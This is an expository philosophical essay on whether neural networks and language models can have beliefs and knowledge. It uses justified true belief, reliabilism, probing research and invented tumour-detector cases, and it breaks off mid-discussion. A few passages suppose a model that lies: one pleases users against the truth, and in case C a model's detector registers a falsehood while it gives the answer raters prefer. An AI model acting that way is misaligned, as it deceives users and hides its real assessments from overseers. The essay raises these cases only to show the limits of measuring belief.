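# Whether AI systems can have knowledge: reliability, proper function and the status of their internal detectors

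## Knowledge, justification and the detectors inside a neural network

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can know anything is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of beliefs. The question has become more concrete since researchers began to look inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Some internal states or components of these networks, called *detectors*, vary with a fact about the world, such as whether a medical scan shows a tumour. Some detectors are *unusual*, meaning that they rely on cues or processing that the people who judge the system do not use or cannot follow.

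Even if a detector is right nearly every time, it isn't obvious that the system containing it knows anything. A smoke alarm is right nearly every time too, and hardly anyone thinks it knows there is a fire. But a person can know there is a bird in a tree without knowing how her visual system produced that belief, so the opacity of a process doesn't rule out knowledge. This matters when an unusual detector leads a system to contradict a doctor or an answer key. Somebody then has to decide which to trust, and that decision depends partly on the epistemic status of the detector's output.

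### Justified true belief

The verb "know" has several meanings. Susan can know Alyssa, know how to ride a bicycle, and know that Alyssa is a musician. Only the last is *propositional knowledge*, knowledge that something is the case. This is the kind at issue when someone asks whether a network that labels a scan "tumour" knows that the patient has a tumour.

According to a well-known analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Philosophers often call this the traditional view, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes its supposed wide acceptance as a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled it out were mainly its twentieth-century critics. The analysis is still the usual starting point because each condition excludes something that plainly isn't knowledge.

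The truth condition rules out false beliefs, so nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, however sure they feel. The belief condition requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking one answer likelier than another. This condition is already hard to apply to neural networks, whose outputs are usually graded numbers. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If William flips a coin, convinces himself for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but not knowledge.

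A belief has *justification* when someone holds it properly. Most epistemologists don't require the believer to have given an argument for it. Few people have ever defended the claim that five plus five equals ten, and many would struggle to, yet they know it. But the believer must hold the belief because of good grounds, not merely have them. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores all of it, and comes to believe that the place is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. Similarly, a neural network may contain information that would support an answer but produce the answer from something else.

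The three conditions are not enough for knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) describes a man named Smith who has applied for the same job as Jones. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

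The usual lesson, as stated in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that a justified belief can be true by luck, and that such luck is incompatible with knowledge. One early response added a fourth condition for knowledge, that the believer must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This explains why Smith lacks knowledge, since he reasoned from the false premise that Jones would be hired, but it doesn't exclude cases where someone simply looks, infers nothing, and happens to be right. Those cases are more worrying for neural networks, because a detector may respond to an image without anything that deserves to be called inference, and could still be right by luck.

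No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance since. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses the word *warrant* for whatever must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. The term is useful because it leaves open what that is. On the usual reading of his case, Smith has justification but lacks warrant.

### Internalism, externalism, and two meanings of "external"

*Internalism* is the view that what justifies a belief must either lie within the believer's mental states or be accessible to the believer. Some internalists count only what the believer could find by reflection. Others, called mentalists, count anything in the believer's mind, even if the believer couldn't find it by reflection. Feldman and Conee distinguish the two positions in *Internalism Defended* and suggest that philosophers conflated them by assuming that we have special access only to mental items.

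According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists hold that if two thinkers are exact internal duplicates, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists deny this. They hold that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts outside the believer's awareness, such as how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs (the central idea of process reliabilism) or whether the believer's faculties are working as they are supposed to (the idea behind theories of proper function). Externalists can still take the believer's own perspective into account, since a theory that requires both internal and external conditions counts as externalist if it allows duplicates to differ in which beliefs are justified.

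Philosophers remain divided between externalism and internalism about justification. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world which view they favoured. Of the 1,621 whose responses appear in PhilPapers' *Epistemic justification*, 50.5% accepted or leaned towards externalism and 35.7% internalism, with about 6% favouring some combination. So neither view can be cited as the accepted theory to settle the status of a network's detectors.

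Epistemologists call a state internal to a person if it is part of her perspective or she can discover it by reflection. The pH of her blood is therefore external, even though it is inside her body. Similarly, an activation in the middle of a neural network is inside the hardware, but an internalist would count it as internal only if the network had a perspective or some access to its own states.

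Externalism about *content*, a separate view that shares the name, says that what a mental state is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares this to a mosquito bite: a mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect copy is not one. The best-known argument comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is identical to Earth except that the liquid in the lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, which nobody in 1750 could have told apart from H2O. An Earthling of that year and his exact counterpart on Twin Earth have the same feelings and inner monologue, but Putnam holds that when each says "water", the Earthling refers to H2O and his counterpart refers to XYZ. Putnam's claim was about the meaning of words, and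 other philosophers extended it to beliefs.

The two externalisms answer different questions, one about a state's content and the other about its epistemic standing, and someone could accept either without the other. Two hospitals might install copies of the same tumour-finding network, with identical weights. In the first hospital, a faint texture appears in scans because tumours alter the tissue. In the second, a faulty scanner prints the same texture on images at random. Each copy receives an identical image and responds "tumour", and each patient does have a tumour. The question about content is whether the responding state is about tumours in both hospitals or only about a texture. Even if it is about tumours in both, the question about standing remains, because the first copy was right through a dependable link between texture and disease and the second was right by accident, although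 nothing inside the two machines differs.

The view that takes this difference seriously can be called *internal-state externalism*. It holds that whether an internal state counts as knowledge depends on facts outside the system. This is trivially true in one sense, because knowledge requires truth and the truth about a patient's tumour lies outside the network. The claim is interesting only if other outside facts still matter when truth is held fixed, as it is in the two hospitals.

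### How training shapes a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. On the standard account, given in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result on. That result is the unit's *activation*, the numerical value that a unit or group of units takes on a given input. Once training is over, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each new image or sentence.

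During training, the network produces an output for an example, a formula called the loss measures how bad the output was, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Suppose a network gives a scan a 0.3 probability of showing a tumour, and a biopsy later finds one. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is about 1.20. If the network had given 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The algorithm therefore changes the weights to raise the probability for scans like this one, and repeats the procedure over thousands or millions of examples. Nobody specifies which features of the image the network should use, so any feature that correlates with the correct label can gain influence, including one that no human has noticed.

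The correct label comes from an *evaluator*, which is a person, answer key, test or other model that judges an AI system's outputs. During training, the evaluator's verdicts are used to compute the loss, so they help shape the network even when they are mistaken. After training, the evaluator still judges outputs, but its verdicts no longer change the weights.

Chatbots are trained with more than one kind of evaluator. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, where the correct answer is the token that actually comes next. Developers then train it on examples of good responses, and after that on people's rankings of its responses, so that it favours the sort of answer people ranked highly. As a source of correction, a biopsy is close to the fact of interest, though laboratories do make errors. A ranking is further from it,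 because it records what a person thought of an answer, and a person can approve of something false.

Millière and Buckner warn that a trained model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, because the test items appeared in its training data or because a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. Failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability being tested, since something unrelated may have interfered. They also argue that we can't infer everything a model does from what it was trained to do. A network trained only to predict text may pick up other abilities, and finding out which ones requires examining the trained network.

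One tool for that examination is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether a language model registers that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to classify each subject as singular or plural from those activations. If the probe then does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry that information.

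Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe establishes only a correlation, and that the information it reads from a model's activations may play no part in producing the output. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the activations and observe the effect. In experiments they cite, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information. Much of the argument about machine knowledge depends on this difference between what a probe can find in a network and what the network does with it.

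### Four test cases

A neural network can acquire a detector in different ways, and theories of knowledge differ on whether that history matters. Four invented cases separate these histories, though researchers have found real detectors that resemble those in some of the cases.

In case A, a hospital trains a network to classify scans, and every label in the training set comes from a biopsy. The network is very accurate. Investigators trace its success to a detector that responds to a fine texture in the tissue, which no radiologist uses and most cannot see even when someone points to it. Nobody can explain why the texture is linked to cancer. When this detector responds and the patient does have a tumour, does the network know that she has one?

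In Case B, a researcher trains a probe on the same network's activations, and the probe identifies the patient's sex with high accuracy. The network's training labels did not include sex, and its training never compared the state that carries this information with the patient's actual sex. The later layers may use that state to classify tumours, or it may have no effect. Is reliability enough for knowledge when the network tracks something only as a by-product of training for another task?

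Case C is a language model that answers yes-or-no questions of fact. Human raters judged its answers during training, which favoured whatever answers they approved. The model formed a detector that varies with whether a statement is true, partly through cues that the raters cannot follow. Suppose that both answers are equally common, that the detector is right 97% of the time and a rater 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The detector is then more accurate than the raters whose approval shaped it. Is it supposed to track the truth, or what raters will accept? And how does a rater's disagreement affect its claim to knowledge?

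In case D, engineers take a fully trained network that answers questions about patients' records and wire a new signal into one of its middle layers. The signal comes from a blood-testing device and is high when the patient has a certain infection and low when she does not, with very few errors. Training never adjusted the network's weights to this signal, so if it improves the answers, it does so because of how the engineers connected it or by accident. The network now contains a state that tracks the infection at least as well as the texture detector tracks tumours. Can engineers give a network knowledge by installing a reliable signal, or must the rest of the network first have learned to use it?

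## Whether an AI's internal state can be a belief

A digital thermometer with a speaker could announce the temperature of a room every minute and never be wrong by more than a tenth of a degree. When it announces "twenty degrees" in a room at twenty degrees, the sentence is true and a highly reliable process produced it. Still, few people would say the thermometer knows the temperature. The natural explanation is that it doesn't believe anything, and most accounts of knowledge require belief.

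It is harder to say what the thermometer would need in order to have a belief. Greater accuracy or a larger vocabulary wouldn't be enough. Using the reading to control something seems more promising, but a thermostat does this when it switches on the heating, and most people are no readier to credit it with beliefs. In both devices, the reading is connected to almost nothing else, whereas a person who believes that the room is at twenty degrees can conclude that the ice on the table will melt, and can give up the belief on noticing that the thermometer is above a radiator.

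Piccinini and Hetherington treat knowing a fact as a kind of know-how. On their account, to know that P, an agent must know how to represent the fact that P, ground the representation in that fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. A thermometer's reading is grounded in the temperature, which causes it, but the thermometer doesn't use the reading to guide action. If an engineer added a memory card and a switch for the heating, the device would meet the conditions in a very thin sense, so whether it knows the temperature depends a lot on how rich its use of the reading has to be.

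### A detector that nothing uses

The same doubt arises about whether a detector inside a neural network is a belief or only a reading that someone else can take. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state of a large language model (LLM) as belief-like.

- *Accuracy*: what a probe reads from the state is mostly true, on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to have got it right.
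- *Coherence*: the readings roughly obey logic and probability theory, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

All four come in degrees, and the more fully a state meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief.

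In one version of case B, the state that carries the patient's sex has no effect on the network's output. The state still meets the accuracy criterion, since the probe is right nearly every time. But Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a state with no effect on the output can't help explain that.

Coherence is difficult to test. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is female, it gives 0.1 to "male", but that follows from arithmetic inside the probe and isn't evidence about the network. A real test would need the network to process "not female" or "female and over sixty", and an image classifier doesn't process sentences. Language models do, so the criterion can rule out some of their internal states as beliefs. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy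 of probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

The state doesn't meet the uniformity condition, because it carries information about only one kind of fact. The texture detector in case A doesn't meet it either, but I doubt that this alone shows the detector isn't a belief.

The uniformity criterion suits a general marker of truth that a model could attach to any sentence, and the detector in case C may be one. The detectors in cases A, B and D each track a single fact, so a fairer requirement for them is that the same reading works across hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which serves the people trying to read the model.

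The silent detector clearly fails the criterion of use. Researchers can test for use by altering the state and checking whether the model's output changes, as in the experiments on grammatical number. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect on the output depends on the model's goals. A model trying to deceive someone would also do better with true beliefs, but it would produce quite different sentences from an honest model.

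A person can go years without using a belief about an old postcode, but would still use it to fill in a form that required the postcode. By contrast, no image would make the image network use its silent state. A language model is a less clear case, since a detector that has no effect with one prompt may have an effect with another. Researchers would have to try a wide range of prompts before calling it idle.

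### Representation and dispositions to act

Using an internal state is still not enough to make it a belief, as the thermostat suggests. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve. They conclude that the models do have such internal states, but leave the question about dispositions open.

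They argue for representation by working through the conditions that leading theories impose. On informational theories, a state must carry information about what it represents. The philosopher Fred Dretske required that the fact be certain given the state, provided that background conditions hold; others require only that the state make the fact more probable. A detector that is right 97% of the time easily meets the weaker standard. Other theories require that the state cause behaviour, that it take part in something like ordinary reasoning, that its structure mirror the structure of what it represents, or that a process of selection produced it.

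Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the contents of the squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the moves the model predicted. This is good evidence of an internal state that carries information and affects the model's output. The evidence about reasoning is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules, and they accept that representations in language models may be extremely complex and sensitive to context.

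They also answer the objection that a model trained only on text has no contact with what the text is about. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both. So a state can represent something without the direct link that sight provides. This seems right, and it matters for unusual detectors because the faint texture in case A might likewise share a cause with cancer.

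Dispositions to act are a greater difficulty. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. On this view, beliefs and desires are linked, since to believe that it is raining is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were raining. The tumour network fits this account badly because it only labels scans, which leaves little for a desire to explain and no range of actions for its "belief" to guide.

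Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents, which are language models with access to tools, divide a task into parts, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains a bug. But users set the agents' goals, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model's underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, is stable while its words vary, so some of the instability comes from lying. Goldstein and Levinstein also count it against current agents that each session starts without memory of the last. This seems less important, since it depends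 on how developers build the agent, and an agent can keep files.

The philosopher Grace Helton adds a further requirement. As Goldstein and Levinstein present her argument, a person has a belief only if they are obliged to change it in response to strong counter-evidence, and they can be obliged to do so only if they are able to. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still respond to a correction within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is enough for it to change its mind, even if it later forgets. The image network in case A has no way to take in a correction. If a biopsy comes back clear, the network will still give the same answer to the same scan. If Helton is right, its texture detector is not a belief, however well it tracks tumours.

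The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who analyses belief as a pattern of dispositions, allows for belief without consciousness, though perhaps consciousness is what the thermometer lacks. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which gives some support for separating the two. This isn't decisive, because the sleeper can wake up and think about Paris. But if belief is mainly a matter of how a system is disposed to respond across many situations, a lack of experience needn't prevent a language model from having beliefs, and the thermometer has none simply because it has almost no dispositions.

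### Whether a belief has to aim at the truth

Believing and imagining both involve representing the world, and both can guide what someone does. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that belief is set apart by its standard of correctness. If someone imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective merely because she isn't one. If she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her a more confident cook.

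They grant that language models have states that represent the world and ask whether any of those states has truth as its standard. They argue that none does in a model that has only learned to predict text. Its internal states are supposed to help it capture the patterns in its training text, and a false but simpler picture of the world might do that better, so a state could be false without being defective. Developers can change the standard by training the model further to be truthful, by choosing training texts because they are true, or by connecting the model to a camera or another source of perception.

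Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They reply that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. This example also raises a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If the goal of training sets the standard for a model's states, then evolution's "goal" would seem to set the standard for ours, and a false belief that helped someone to have children would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that evolution selected some human faculties because they deliver truths. But training might likewise have kept some detectors in a model because they were accurate, even if the model was trained only to predict text.

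The disagreement is over whether a state is a belief because of what it does or because of what it is for. Suppose that the network in case B does use the patient's sex when it classifies tumours. The state then meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, however, a belief must have truth as its standard, and nobody trained the network to be right about sex. Case A seems closer to meeting that requirement, since every label came from a biopsy. In case C, raters rewarded answers that they believed, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this connects a model to the raters' opinions and not to the truth. It is a separate question what determines a detector's function, and therefore what the detector is about.

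Their view also bears on whether a model can be irrational. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she breaks norms of rationality that apply to her, whereas a toaster is *arational* because no such norms apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues consider models trained only to predict text arational too, because the text contradicts itself and a model that learned it faithfully would also be inconsistent. Once developers have trained a model for truthfulness, contradictions count as failures, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

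The same holds for degrees of belief, or *credences*. To measure a model's credence in a proposition, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether the proposition is true. They then divide the total probability it gives to all the ways of answering yes by the total probability of all yes and no answers. Suppose a model gives 0.54 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.06 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to evasive answers. Its credence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9.

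Suppose the same method finds a credence of 0.3 in the opposite proposition. The two add up to 1.2, which breaks the rules of probability. An argument from the philosopher James Joyce explains why this is a fault in anything that aims at the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between each credence and the truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

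- If the proposition is true, the model scores (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.10. If it is false, the model scores (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 1.30.
- Credences of 0.8 and 0.2, which do add up to 1, would score 0.08 if the proposition is true and 1.28 if it is false.

Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair does better either way. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every case.

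The method measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, which is belief as shown in a model's answers. They accept that it wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie. This seriously limits its use in case C, where a detector might register that a statement is false while the model gives the answer that raters prefer. The formula would then give a high value for the model's credence in the statement, and researchers could find the conflict only by examining the model's internal state.

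Their argument also bears on case D. They hold that coherence norms apply to a model's present state however it arose, even if engineers edited it from outside. So if the new signal is a belief that the patient has an infection, and the model also believes from her records that she has none, then a model that aims at the truth ought to resolve the conflict. It remains to be shown that the signal is a belief.

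### Five definitions of knowledge and a survey

Computer scientists often say that a model knows a fact if it can complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares this usage with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, adapted to language models. The researchers also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate the definitions. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

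| Definition | A model knows that p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes p, along with everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a rationale for the belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
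| Intellectual virtue | p is true and the model believes p purely because of truthfulness | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | the model believes p, and the belief probably leads to other correct and relevant beliefs | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Whether a model knows a particular fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3, a language model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that, under the true-belief definition, Llama-3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers imply that they aren't. Under the definition based on predictive accuracy, it does know, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs leads to correct predictions nearly all the time. It also knows under the justified-belief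 definition, because it could give correct steps leading to the answer.

The verdict under the true-belief definition seems too harsh. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation, like "birds fly", which someone can accept while knowing the exceptions. The definition also requires a believer to accept everything that follows from her beliefs, which no human does.

The silent detector in case B would not count as having knowledge under any of the definitions based on belief. For Fierro and colleagues, a model believes a claim when it gives that claim high confidence compared with the alternatives, but the tumour network gives no answers about sex. Only the knowledge bank definition might fit, with the bank understood as a store from which someone could extract what the model knows. Both groups rejected that definition, the philosophers overwhelmingly.

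The survey had 105 respondents, although the paper's abstract gives 100. Of the respondents, 50.4% described themselves as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot know things. Asked whether large language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. Both groups were more favourable to the idea that such models could have knowledge in theory. Among the philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% said no, and among the computer scientists, 55% said yes and 21% said no.

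These figures are only a rough guide to expert opinion. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts. Respondents rated informal statements about a made-up discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. The statements left out the requirement that a believer accept whatever follows from her beliefs, so the ratings for true belief don't measure what people think of the strict version in the table.

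### Whether the question is a category mistake

Some critics would reject the whole discussion. Krzanowski and Lipińska claim that attributing knowledge to an AI system is a *category mistake*, which means treating a thing as a kind of thing it isn't. The standard example, from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. If they are right, "the network knows that she has a tumour" is nonsensical, like "the number seven is heavy", rather than a factual error that better evidence could correct.

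Goddu, Noë and Thompson give a closely related argument in *LLMs don't know anything*. A map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because they are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In their view, language models are also tools, and perform our tasks rather than tasks of their own. They add that prediction can't provide an understanding of causes, which people gain by acting on the world. Someone who watches lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them.

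The comparison with a map works less well for unusual detectors. A map passes on what its maker already knew. In case A, no one knew that the texture indicated cancer, and before the network produced its output no one knew that this patient had a tumour. So the network isn't passing on what its makers knew, but this doesn't show that the network knows the patient has a tumour. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of animal tracks in snow, from which we can learn what passed in the night although the snow knows nothing about it.

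The point about causes is also limited. A person can know that a light is red without knowing what makes it red, and a network could presumably know that a patient has a tumour without understanding what tumours do. A tool can also serve other people's purposes and still know things, as a guide dog does. Goddu and colleagues would reply that a dog is an agent with needs of its own and a language model isn't. That may be true, but it is a claim about what these systems are like, and classifying them as tools doesn't establish it. The survey provides a little evidence that attributing knowledge to language models isn't a category mistake, since a majority of the computer scientists and about a quarter of the philosophers thought that the models could have knowledge in theory, although many people can make the same mistake.

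### Paul's instrumental knowledge

Goddu and colleagues were replying to an article by Ilker Yildirim and L.A. Paul, who proposed that language models have *instrumental knowledge*. Goddu and colleagues describe this as success at producing the next token in particular kinds of task. Yildirim and Paul contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, which they thought language models might also have. In the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, Paul set out an account with three conditions: the system has an instrumental belief, the belief is true, and a reliable process produced it.

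Whether a system has instrumental knowledge depends mostly on the condition of instrumental belief. If that condition required only a state that helps a system do its task, the talking thermometer would meet it and so would have instrumental knowledge of the temperature. Yildirim and Paul's earlier article suggests a stricter reading. They took a model's appropriate outputs as evidence that it had learned the structure of the task, which a thermometer never does. On that reading, the texture detector in case A could be an instrumental belief if the network has learned something about the structure of classifying scans and hasn't just attached a label to a texture.

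Truth is the simplest condition, and a biopsy can usually show whether it is met. The condition assumes that the state has a definite content for the biopsy to confirm. Reliable production separates instrumental knowledge from a lucky guess, and this requirement puts Paul's account close to process reliabilism.

Paul's account assumes that language models lack world models, meaning internal representations of how things are arranged and affect one another. That is too strong as a general claim. Besides Othello-GPT, Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks formed internal states corresponding to the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the process's possible states. Other studies they cite found world models that were patchy or incoherent. If some language models have world models, Paul's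 three conditions could still be correct, but "instrumental" might understate what those models know.

The account also assumes that the process works as its engineers defined it. But engineers don't choose the detectors that training produces, and in case A they didn't know that the texture existed. One could say that they defined the process as "learn to match the biopsies", and that the network does this by detecting the texture. That description doesn't fit case B, where the engineers defined a process for finding tumours and didn't set out to build a state that tracks the patient's sex. If a state is reliably produced only when it comes from the process they defined, this one isn't, however accurate it is. If any reliable process will do, the state meets the condition, but the engineers' definition no longer determines which process to assess.

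## Reliability and the choice of process

Reliable production, the last of Paul's three conditions, is central to a family of theories that explain knowledge by the link between a belief and the fact it is about. On these theories, the tumour network in case A doesn't need to understand why it answered "tumour", as long as its answer depends on tumours in the right way. The theories differ on what the right way is. Applying them also requires a description of the process that led to the answer, which is surprisingly hard to choose. The theories are about beliefs, so we will assume for now that the network's answers are beliefs.

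### Four conditions on a detector

The philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief formed without inference to a thermometer reading. When a good thermometer reads twenty degrees, the laws of nature ensure that the temperature is twenty degrees. He held that a true belief of this kind is knowledge if the believer has some property such that, by a law of nature, anyone with that property who holds the belief is right. The talking thermometer has this lawlike connection and lacks only the belief. For the tumour network to meet the condition, some property of the network, perhaps its weights together with its type of scanner, would have to guarantee that a tumour is present whenever the detector responds.

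Alvin Goldman set a weaker condition in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). In a passage quoted in Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), he observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. His view, called *process reliabilism*, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs, provided that nothing defeats it. The detector in case C could meet this condition, since it is right 97% of the time, but it wouldn't meet Armstrong's unless a narrower description of its situation excluded the errors.

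A process's tendency to give correct answers can differ from its track record. Juan Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, points out that a good process may fail, or a bad one succeed, by chance on the few occasions when anyone uses it. If a hospital used a network on three patients and then scrapped it, three correct answers wouldn't make the network reliable. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel 2012) defends Goldman against cases such as Truetemp, a man with a thermometer implanted in his head, and also takes reliability to concern more than a run of correct answers. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the idea to algorithms to settle when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output, not whether the algorithm knows anything.

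Robert Nozick's condition, which philosophers call *sensitivity*, applies to the particular belief. It requires that the believer would not have held the belief by the same method if it had been false. Ernest Sosa and others proposed *safety* as an improvement, which requires that the believer could not easily have gone wrong by forming the belief in that way. For the belief that a patient has a tumour, sensitivity depends on what would have happened if there had been no tumour, however unlikely that was, while safety depends only on what could easily have happened.

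The following case separates these conditions. Everyone who carries a certain inherited mutation develops a distinctive tissue scar by thirty and, unless treated, a tumour by forty. The only treatment that has ever prevented the tumour is a drug that one clinic abroad tried on a few dozen carriers, and it left the scar in place. A hospital that scans only people over fifty uses a network with a detector for the scar. The hospital scans a carrier who has never been to the clinic, the detector responds, and she has a tumour.

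| Condition | What it requires of the detector's response | In the scar case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawlike connection (Armstrong) | A law of nature guarantees a tumour whenever a network with the right properties responds | Fails, because a carrier who took the drug would have the scar and no tumour |
| Process reliabilism (Goldman) | The process behind the response mostly yields truths | Holds, because almost everyone with the scar has a tumour |
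| Sensitivity (Nozick) | Without a tumour, the detector would not have responded | Fails, because only the drug would have prevented her tumour, and the scar would have remained |
| Safety | The detector could not easily have responded without a tumour | Holds, because she could not easily have taken the drug |

Sensitivity seems too strict here. A doctor who recognised the scar and knew what it meant would surely know that the patient had a tumour, even though the drug would have fooled the doctor too. Safety and Goldman's condition fit that judgement better.

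A defender of Armstrong could also argue that the detector meets his condition. The condition requires only that some suitable property exist, so the defender could choose the property of being a network in a hospital that treats nobody who has taken the drug. Such a network would never respond to the scar when there is no tumour. But whether the detector meets the condition then depends on how much of its situation the description includes, and the same problem arises for Goldman's processes and Nozick's methods.

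### The same detector in two clinics

A process is reliable only over some range of situations, and its reliability can change greatly from one situation to another. Suppose that a detector responds to 95% of patients who have a tumour (its sensitivity) and gives no response for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). This medical sense of "sensitivity" is different from Nozick's. Two clinics each use the detector to scan 10,000 patients. In one, half the patients have a tumour, perhaps because other doctors refer only suspicious cases. The other screens the general public, and 1% of its patients have a tumour.

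| | Referral clinic | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tumour | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive answers | 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| False positive answers | 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 | 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 |
| Share of positive answers that are right | 4,750 / 5,000 = 95% | 95 / 590 ≈ 16% |

In general, if *b* is the proportion of patients with a tumour, the share of positive answers that are correct is 0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)). The detector is the same in both clinics, but in the screening clinic patients without a tumour outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces about five false positives for every true positive.

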